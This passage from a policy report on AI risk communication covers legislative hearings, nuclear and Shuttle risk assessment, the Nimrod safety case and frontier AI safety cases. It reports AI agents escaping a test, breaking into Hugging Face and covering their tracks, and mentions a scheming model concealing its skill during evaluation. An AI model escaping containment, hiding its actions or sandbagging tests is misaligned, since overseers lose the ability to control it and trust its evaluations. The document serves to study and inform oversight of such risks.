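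This wording makes the disagreement among experts clear and separates what systems can do now from what they may do later. It also held up fairly well after the Hugging Face incident, which came five months after the second edition. The report had defined loss of control as a situation with no clear way to regain it, and OpenAI found out what its agents were doing within days. But like "limited evidence, low agreement", the wording doesn't give the odds. A reader can't tell whether "modest" means one in twenty or one in ten thousand, or how many experts are in each group. Instead, the report describes an "evidence dilemma" for legislators, in which rules made early may turn out to be useless, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

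ControlAI, a British campaign group, has invoked the authority of the 2023 statement directly with legislators. In May 2025 it reported that it had briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies in about half a year. It said that few of them knew much about AI risk, and that about one in three went on to back its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The text they signed begins by citing the extinction warning from Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads.

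This account is valuable because it involves practising politicians, whom few experiments have included. It also suggests that talking about extinction can sometimes persuade politicians, although extinction came last when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on the American public. But the evidence is thin. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who don't, and ControlAI had no comparison group that heard a more hedged or more confident version. A signature also shows that someone was persuaded, but not whether they understood how uncertain the claim was.

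### The charge of alarmism

Critics make two complaints about the warnings, one of which concerns motive. *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'* (Brennan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an academic at Trinity College Dublin had dismissed an Anthropic warning as marketing, a suspicion much like David Sacks's. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and strict rules can benefit a company that can afford to follow them.

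It fits former employees less well. Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo had given up jobs at the companies they criticised, and Kokotajlo was asking for rules that would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most. They may have other motives, such as attracting donors to a nonprofit or justifying a decision to resign. But a bad motive doesn't make a claim false, and a committee does better to look for something it can check. Kokotajlo suggested one test. The heads of the leading companies have publicly agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the race for more capable systems. If they mean it, he said, progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI will visibly slow down. If it doesn't, legislators can take that into account when they judge the warnings.

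The other complaint is about evidence. The Irish experts in Brennan's article questioned the evidence for the claim that advanced AI could escape human control. A month later OpenAI's agents got out of their test and covered their tracks, which answers only part of the objection, because escaping from a test for a few days is far from escaping permanently. In September, the Irish Times' *Will AI kill us all?* (2026) took a middle position, that AI can sound terrifying but the real dangers "are not yet clear". Most of the witnesses who gave high numbers could accept that sentence, but would add that the dangers can be large even if they are unclear.

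### Companies that give no figure

After the former insiders spoke in New York, policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took questions. None could put a number on the worst case, according to Stan (2026) in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. This troubled the Speaker, Julie Menin. In *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs*, Edwards (2026) mocked the executives for bringing up diseases to evade questions about safety. Cures matter to a legislature weighing benefits against risks, but they don't answer a question about how large the risk is. SpaceXAI did not send anyone, despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court over it. Altman had also declined an invitation to the Senate hearing, according to Hawley.

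Companies have better reasons for not giving a probability than their witnesses' testimony suggested. No laboratory has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a team following the IPCC's guidance would refuse to state one on such evidence. A company's figure would also mislead more than an individual's, because people would assume it came from secret test results. They would quote a line such as "Google puts the risk at 2%" for years as if it were a finding. Thousands of people at a large company disagree about the risk, and a policy executive has no good way to average their views. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably prefer that companies give no number rather than a made-up one.

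Companies also have a less admirable reason to keep quiet, which is legal risk. The day before the Senate hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and an executive's public estimate could be cited in a similar case. This explains the companies' caution, but it leaves legislators without the estimates.

The defence justifies only the missing number. At Anthropic, Hubinger has publicly given an estimate, and Amodei, the chief executive, told an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". An Anthropic witness who says only that nobody can quantify the risk leaves out Amodei's view, and so fails the test of honesty, which includes disclosing dissent and gaps. The refusal also did badly on credibility, because it left lawmakers with only the former employees' figures.

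A witness could have given a better answer, such as: "We have no company figure. Last month we asked 40 of our safety researchers for the chance of a lasting loss of control by 2050. Their answers ranged from under 1% to 40%, and none is based on a measurement. I can tell you what we have measured, and what result would make us stop." This survey is invented, but any of the four companies could run one in a week.

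The British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions for the session of 13 October, including whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent testing, and whether they would accept a duty to report deception by their models or signs that human control was failing. None of the questions asks for a probability. The witness list in the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) shows that all four companies sent policy executives. These executives can commit a company to a rule or refuse to, but can't say much about the odds of extinction, so the committee's choice of questions was sensible.

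The order of witnesses also helped. Former insiders and independent researchers spoke first, and the committee put their evidence to the companies straight away. Kokotajlo said that at OpenAI he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance there to calling the technology "dangerous". He told MPs that whether it is dangerous "does not depend on whether you call it dangerous". Adler acknowledged that he had left in late 2024 and that the culture might have changed since, which let MPs know how old his evidence was without hurting his credibility.

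Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached conclusions he could act on. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), he cited whistleblower warnings, "disarray among the tech giants" over safety rules, and officials' admission that the government had not decided how or when to act. Five weeks later, the committee published a report on the gaps in British AI law.

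By the end of November, the debate in Westminster had moved to whether AI was speeding up its own development. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute wrote that companies had begun to use AI to help build new models, and that there was "evidence that this is accelerating development". It called the eventual extent "highly uncertain", including whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involvement. The institute stated firmly what it had observed and expressed doubt only about how far the trend would go, whereas the White House's 1989 edits to Hansen's testimony had done the opposite.

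Anthropic's own evidence on the subject came in a letter of 4 December (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). METR had studied the company's internal data and found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It also estimated, "with substantial uncertainty", that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. If both estimates are right, the rate without AI would have been less than about 1.5 times the earlier one. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR. Company witnesses could have offered this kind of figure in New York, since an outside body had measured part of it and labelled the rest as an estimate.

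But Anthropic had removed parts of METR's report before publication, and it refused to show them to the committee because they could help competitors. Anthropic candidly acknowledged in the letter that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Commercial secrecy is a fair reason not to publish something, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that can read it in private. Byrne (2026) made that point the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A company can defend not giving a probability of catastrophe on the grounds that nobody has one, but Anthropic already has the full report.

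## Residual risk in nuclear, aerospace and military safety submissions

In New York, none of the AI companies could estimate the probability of the worst case. Nuclear operators routinely give their regulators such estimates, even for accidents that have never happened at their plants. They calculate them from how often pumps and valves fail and how often people make mistakes, and a regulator can challenge each step. Since the 1970s these calculations have exposed weaknesses in reactors and spacecraft, but officials have also used them to claim far more certainty than anyone had.

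### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

The standard method is probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers use it to identify what can go wrong and to estimate how likely that is and what the consequences would be, as Bartel explains in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They start with a fault, such as a leak, and draw an event tree that branches wherever a defence could work or fail.

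Suppose a pipe carrying cooling water springs a serious leak once in 100 years. Emergency pumps should then start, but they fail 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail, operators try to restore cooling by hand, and they fail 1 time in 10. If the operators also fail, the fuel melts, and the containment building fails to hold the radioactivity 1 time in 20. Multiplying these invented figures along each path gives the following results.

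| Pumps | Operators | Containment | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Not needed | No damage | About 1 in 100 |
| Fail | Restore cooling | Not needed | No melting | 1 in 11,000 |
| Fail | Fail | Holds | Melted fuel, little release | 1 in 105,000 |
| Fail | Fail | Fails | Large release | 1 in 2 million |

The residual risk from this leak is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of melted fuel, which includes a 1 in 2 million chance of a large release. A full assessment adds up the results of many such trees.

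No plant has had enough emergencies for engineers to measure how often its emergency pumps fail together, so they estimate this with a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure of a system to the failures of its parts. If either of two pumps is enough and each fails 1 time in 10, both fail 1 time in 100, provided the failures are independent. But a shared fault could disable both pumps, for example if a technician fitted the wrong seal to each. If that happens 1 time in 20, the large release becomes about six times as likely.

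Such common-cause failures invalidated an early attempt to calculate these probabilities. In the 1960s a contractor told the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The Commission realised that nobody could believe this. When a result is that small, the chance that the calculation has left something out (argument doubt, in the language of AI safety cases) is far larger than the result. In the 1950s, some experts had refused to give the Commission any figure because doing so would lend credence to the idea that the chance could be estimated.

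### The Reactor Safety Study

The Commission tried again in 1972, with a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. After three years the team published NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It expected most melts to kill nobody. The executive summary presented the results through comparisons:

- An accident at any of 100 reactors that killed 1,000 people or more was as likely as a meteor killing that many in an American population centre, about 1 in a million per year.
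- Other disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.
- A person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles.

These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident, as a footnote explained. Elsewhere the summary estimated that an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That is about 5,000 cases over 30 years. The summary correctly noted that these would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancers normally expected each year in the exposed population.

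The comparisons also put measured risks next to modeled ones. The death rate for car accidents came from recorded deaths. American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, a record that by itself rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. Any claim of a lower rate depended on the model. In 1974 the Commission's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker. Poker odds can be calculated exactly, so the comparison implied a precision that the study didn't have.

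According to notes under the summary's graphs, the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five either way. Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, complained in 1977 that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty and asked for an independent group to rewrite the summary. The NRC, which had taken over regulation in 1975, instead asked seven experts to review the whole study.

*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method used in the study under review. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands were too narrow. The study team had too little data, had treated common-cause failures poorly and had made statistical mistakes. The reviewers also pointed out that no event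 tree can be shown to be complete. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a risk far below what experience had demonstrated. The report printed his dissent in a footnote.

The nuclear industry's defenders disagreed with the study's critics about the size of the risk but agreed that the study was overconfident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12, but also found its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

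On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, sent three congressional committee chairmen a new policy statement. In it, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer regarded the figure for overall accident risk as reliable (Hendrie 1979). Staff could send out the study only with the review and the statement attached, much as Sherman Kent's office had printed a red warning across its tables.

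The statement also supported wider use of risk assessment, but the public mainly heard the retraction. That month, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* said the government had admitted that some of the reassurance it had been "peddling" was unfounded. If the 1975 summary had given wider error bands and explained what they left out, the NRC would have had much less to retract.

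Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators misled by their instruments shut off pumps that the reactor needed. The body of the study had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of meltdowns, while most safety work focused on large pipe breaks. Lewis and his colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect this finding. The study had analysed a different make of reactor and did not predict the exact sequence of events, but it had directed attention to the right kind of accident. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the agency's historian, credits the accident with rescuing the method.

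The study's headline estimate, one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, fits the record less well. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett count three core-melt accidents worldwide in 15,080 reactor-years up to 2012, or about 1 in 5,000, four times the estimate. They count Fukushima once, although three reactors melted there. Three accidents are too few to settle whether the estimate was too low, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 24,000, which just includes it. The world's reactors also include designs, such as Chernobyl's, that Rasmussen's team never examined.

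### What NASA thought the Space Shuttle would do

Estimates of the same risk can differ widely within one organisation. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing seven people, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA staff's risk estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

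The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets was evidence against the managers' estimate. Of nearly 2,900 rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought great care might bring this below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

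NASA officials also treated warning signs as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters, in one case through a third of the seal's radius. Because a seal in a test had failed only when cut one full radius deep, officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not designed to crack at all.

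NASA also loosened its definition of failure. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. After finding cracks in its engines, NASA eventually argued that only a completely fractured blade counted. Under that definition, no engine had ever failed.

NASA lost two Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right. But the risk was not the same on every flight. Later analysts used everything NASA had learned to estimate the risk at the start of the program, and Benjamin and colleagues compared that result with earlier estimates.

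| Estimate made in | Chance of losing the crew | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | Failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | Partial risk assessment |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Partial risk assessment |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk assessment |
| Hindsight, for the first flight in 1981 | 1 in 12 | Full risk assessment, adjusted to the original design |

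Even the engineers had been too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk did not fall appreciably during the first 25 flights, because nobody had yet dealt with its main causes. With a constant 1 in 12 risk of loss per flight, NASA still had a 12% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did before Challenger, so that record was weak evidence of safety.

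Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed assessment just before the Challenger accident would have understated the risk about fivefold. They want NASA to add a margin for dangers its engineers underrate or don't know about. Launch records support this, since 28% of new rocket models' first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of launches overall. One reason to add a margin, according to Cross and Vesely in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, is that risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already fixed. If an assessment puts a new rocket's risk of failure at 1 in 400, a regulator could reasonably plan for 1 in 100. But choosing that multiplier requires a track record from similar machines.

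According to the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA had assured the public in 1981 that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, which made the loss of trust after the Challenger disaster worse.

### British limits and the duty to go further

Regulators can't decide from a calculated risk alone whether to allow an activity. Rasmussen's team left that judgement to society, although comparing the risk with that from meteors was unlikely to encourage objections. British regulators make the judgement explicit with a tolerability limit, a level of risk above which they will not normally allow an activity. The figures come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

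| Yearly risk of death for one person | How the regulator treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable, except in exceptional circumstances |
| Between that limit and 1 in a million | Tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable; the regulator usually asks for nothing more |

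An operator can easily misuse these limits by applying them to each hazard separately. They apply to a worker's total risk on the job, so someone who faces 20 hazards of 1 in 10,000 each has a total risk of about 1 in 500, double the limit, even though each hazard looks tolerable alone. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize industry's use of such targets more broadly in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

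Limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people could die at once. A plant with a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing all 10,000 of its neighbours poses a "broadly acceptable" risk to each of them, as would scattered small hazards that killed one neighbour a century. HSE therefore added a separate criterion for large accidents, which makes it intolerable for the yearly chance of killing 50 or more people at once to exceed 1 in 5,000.

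Between the limits, operators have to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They must keep making improvements until the next one would cost grossly more than it would gain. An operator usually argues this in four steps:

1. It compares the plant with established good practice and corrects any shortfall. A policy that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published in 2026 lets inspectors draw on official codes, industry standards and foreign practice, according to Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*.
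2. It lists further measures that might reduce the risk, including those it would prefer not to take.
3. It estimates the cost of each and how much harm it would prevent.
4. It adopts every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, and explains why it rejected the others.

Suppose a £5 million filter would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people. Over 40 years it would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000 and the filter costs 12.5 times as much. The law sets no fixed limit on the ratio of cost to benefit, but evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The operator could therefore reject the filter. But if the accident were five times as likely, as Rasmussen's error bands allowed, the ratio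 would fall to 2.5 and the operator might have to buy it. An honest submission would show both results, because the regulator needs to know that the decision depends on an uncertain estimate of the accident's probability.

The operator, or "duty holder", remains legally responsible for the risk even after a British regulator accepts this argument. In American weapons programmes, engineers follow the Defense Department's MIL-STD-882E standard and grade each hazard by severity and probability. A "serious" risk must be accepted by a more senior official than a "medium" one. In the standard, "remote" means a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million over an item's life, far below the 1% to 5% that American intelligence analysts mean by the word.

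"Reasonably practicable" is vague enough that it can lead to too much caution or too little. Many people in the nuclear sector told the British government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) that current interpretations encouraged excessive caution, cost and delay. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define what level of risk is tolerable. Giving elected politicians that decision is defensible, but ministers who want new power stations have a reason to choose a lenient standard. In March 2026 the government promised the UK Parliament an expert panel on how regulators and industry interpret the framework. Wangmo reported that by the end of September some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

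*Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposal to drop the 50-year-old duty to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" but keep fixed dose limits. Companies would then know exactly what they had to achieve, but they would have less reason to make cheap improvements that reduce exposure further below the limits.

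### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government investigation led by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most probably escaped during refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. Designers had created the danger in stages by adding equipment to the aircraft over several decades.

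BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Preparing it should have revealed the danger, but Haddon-Cave wrote that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. NASA's managers had taken the same reassurance from 24 shuttle flights. The people preparing the Nimrod safety case set out to document the aircraft's safety rather than test it, so they had little reason to look hard for evidence that it was unsafe.

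In the Nimrod safety case, BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports. A hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, but nobody properly reconsidered the safety case in response. Haddon-Cave judged that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230.

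He found similar faults in other military safety cases. They were too long and obscure, and they buried serious hazards among trivial ones. Outside contractors often wrote them without enough help from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. Many ignored ageing, went unread after approval, and were audited for procedure but not for engineering. Above all, they were self-fulfilling, because the people writing them had already concluded that the aircraft was safe.

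Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to rename safety cases "risk cases", to encourage writers to look for danger. He said they should be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk, and that people who knew the aircraft should write them. He also called for an independent airworthiness authority and for named individuals with clear responsibility for safety. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, and senior commanders now answer personally for risks to life from the aircraft they operate.

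A short document can still mislead people, as the Reactor Safety Study's readable summary did, so a brief risk case has to put its worst open hazards on the first page. Calling the document a "risk case" also does not guarantee that people will treat it differently from a safety case. Sixteen years after Haddon-Cave's report, the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* still had to say that a safety case should serve the people running a plant and not be "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

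### What the numbers depend on

Nuclear engineers can calculate useful probabilities partly because they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail. They also know from physics that a large release of radioactivity from a reactor requires the fuel to melt, so they can work backwards from melting and have some hope of finding the main routes to it. A plant's design also changes slowly enough that last year's figures still apply this year.

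Small changes can undo that last advantage. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam insulation to the Shuttle's fuel tank, more foam broke off and hit the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues report that this raised the total risk of losing a crew by about 80%. Foam later destroyed Columbia. An assessment made before the change would have understated the risk of flying after it.

Where data are thin, the method can still show how an accident might unfold and which defence matters most. For example, if engineers learn that two pumps share a vulnerable seal, they have enough reason to replace it, even if nobody can say whether the chance of a release is 1 in 300,000 or 1 in 2 million. In 1979 the NRC allowed its staff to use the study's figures to compare designs if they took the reviewers' criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Lewis and colleagues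 advised analysts with inadequate data to state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify", apart from giving upper or lower bounds.

Many of the other safeguards need no failure data, so a developer of a new technology such as AI could adopt them as readily as a nuclear operator. The developer can define failure before testing begins, which would have stopped NASA from redefining a cracked blade as a success. It can investigate a near miss as a design fault instead of counting it as evidence of safety. Reviewers can print a colleague's dissent, as Lewis's group did with von Hippel's. The person who accepts the remaining risk can be required to read the list of open hazards before signing, which on the Nimrod would have meant asking why some 70% of the hazards were still unresolved.

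## What an AI safety case can and cannot show

AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's long records of failed pumps and valves. Most have therefore relied on a simpler argument, that their model could not do serious harm even if someone removed all its safeguards. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It can be made without failure rates, but it requires convincing evidence of what a model cannot do, which is hard to get.

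### A template for arguing inability

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for hacking. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Their top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The developer works down from there:

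1. It divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. It can test for conventional attacks. For novel ones it promises to watch for them, revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the system offline.
2. It describes scenarios for conventional attacks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person with no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest scenarios, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
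3. It chooses test tasks to stand in for each scenario, such as "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.
4. It measures how people of different skill levels do on the puzzles without the model, then checks that the model does not raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
5. It shows that the testers drew out the model's full ability, for example by giving it tools and training it further on similar problems.

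*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains an earlier, similar sketch that lists dangerous "red lines" and gives evidence that the system did not cross them. For each claim, Goemans and colleagues added the known objections, which safety engineers call defeaters.

| What the developer claims | Evidence | Known objections |
|---|---|---|
| It would catch and stop novel attacks | Monitoring, a revision procedure, a shutdown procedure | Harm could come faster than the response; the company has strong incentives not to shut down |
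| It chose the right scenarios | Outside research on threats | Governments may keep serious attack methods secret |
| The puzzles reflect real hacking | Experiments with people, expert opinion | Evaluators may favour tasks the model fails; separate scores may miss what its skills can do together |
| The model showed its full ability | Test records, outside review, further training | Others may hide better techniques; hostile states may have better training data; a scheming model might still conceal its skill |

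A regulator who rejects a safety case's conclusion can point to the exact step that fails, which is difficult when a company says only that it has tested a model thoroughly. But the top claim contains no number. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because nobody can yet reliably tell whether an AI system meets a quantitative one, and a figure would suggest rigour that doesn't exist. However, "unacceptable" is as open to interpretation as "a serious possibility", so two officials could both accept the case and still disagree about how much risk they had accepted.

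Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could clearly hack. For a system like that, a developer has to argue either that safeguards would contain the model (a control argument) or that the model would behave well even where it could do harm (a trustworthiness argument). Both are harder to support with tests than an inability argument, which can rest on a low score on a set of puzzles.

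### How Assurance 2.0 examines the argument

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how strongly a decision-maker should believe the template's top claim. It uses the Assurance 2.0 method, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*.

The developer first checks that each claim follows from the claims beneath it and writes out any hidden assumptions. Barrett and colleagues expanded the template's claim about novel attacks to say that the company would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this one. The company would detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five, and shut the system down within one. The three steps fit within seven days only if no time passes between them, so the developer has to state that as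 a separate claim, which a reviewer can then question.

Next, the developer weighs the evidence for each of the lowest claims by how much it changes the assessor's view. If engineers were already 90% sure that a shutdown procedure would work and a drill makes them 92% sure, the drill has added little. A second source of evidence is most valuable when it could easily have contradicted the first. Monitoring criminals' online chats and collecting companies' security reports would together make a good detection system if each catches attacks that the other misses.

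People then try to find flaws in the argument. A developer's staff want to release their product, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is safe, as the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case did. Barrett and colleagues compare such staff to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side. They recommend that companies appoint challengers internally and then externally. An outside review of one missile defence system found that it might launch inadvertently. For the AI shutdown procedure, a challenger could object that executives who followed it in a drill might ignore it in a real emergency, when following it would cost them money. Until somebody answers an objection like this, every claim that depends on the shutdown counts as unsupported, including the top claim. The comparison with a court assumes that the prosecutor can see the evidence,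 but outside reviewers of AI companies often see only part of it.

Some doubts will remain. The developer must then estimate how likely each one is to matter and how much harm could follow, and someone must decide whether to accept the risk. Barrett and colleagues found that this step fails for novel attacks. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can test for an attack that nobody has imagined. But monitoring may miss such an attack, and an assessor can't judge how bad that would be without knowing what the attack could do. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack whatever form it takes.

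### Why confidence in the top claim is hard to quantify

Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate confidence in the seven-day claim. The argument for it has seven elements: the three smaller claims, an assumption behind the evidence for each, and the assumption that no time passes between steps. They gave these illustrative probabilities of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying all seven gives 17%, if the elements are independent. A more cautious method, which doesn't need independence, subtracts the total doubt from 100% to find the minimum confidence. The doubts are 40, 20, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 20 percentage points, which add up to 150, so the minimum is zero.

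To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every element. A whole safety case is much larger. If it had 70 such elements, the developer would need about 99.93% confidence in each for the same overall confidence. That figure seems hard to justify for a claim such as "executives will switch the system off within a day".

The calculated confidence in a safety case can be low partly because of the arithmetic. Dividing one vague step into five careful ones makes an argument easier to check, but it lowers the calculated confidence because each new step adds some doubt. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the steps as independent. If the same team handles detection and shutdown, a good team will probably succeed at both, so the chance of both succeeding is higher than the product of the two separate chances. A developer could also raise the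 calculated confidence by finding two different lines of evidence for the same claim.

These corrections would not solve the main problem, which is that many of the inputs are judgements about how people and new technology will behave. Working safety engineers share this concern. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods for measuring confidence, and only one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the results are useful for comparing two versions of an argument but should not be trusted as a measure of confidence in either. They think a more realistic goal is for the developer and regulator to share a detailed understanding of the risks and of what the developer has done about them.

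### What clean test results can prove

Repeated tests can give one part of a safety case a defensible number. If a model has the same probability *p* of giving a dangerous answer in each of *n* independent trials, and testers see no dangerous answers, the 95% upper bound on *p* is roughly 3/*n*. This is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no dangerous answers, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, falls to 5%. Drug regulators use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The first three rows below come from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems.

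| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million |

If an expert needed ten minutes to judge each answer, three million trials would take 250 people a year of full-time work.

The bound does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower, just as Hansen's 1% was not the probability that chance had caused the warming. A low failure rate can also produce many failures if there are enough requests. After 299 clean trials, a failure rate of 1 in 100 is still possible, and at that rate a model that received 50,000 dangerous requests a year would answer about 500 of them.

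Clean test results are much weaker evidence about rare harms than about common ones, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose an assessor thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. If the model passes a standard set of 520 harmful prompts without a failure, the assessor should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 44%.

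Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer attempts. Suppose a team would break into an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. Kaur calculates that it would take roughly 4,400 fixed prompts to learn as much about harms at the 1-in-1,000 level. Kaur works for the research arm of a security company, which has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check the arithmetic. It is harder to find out whether the 90% and 10% are right. If the team would do equally well against safe and unsafe models, its failure is no evidence of safety.

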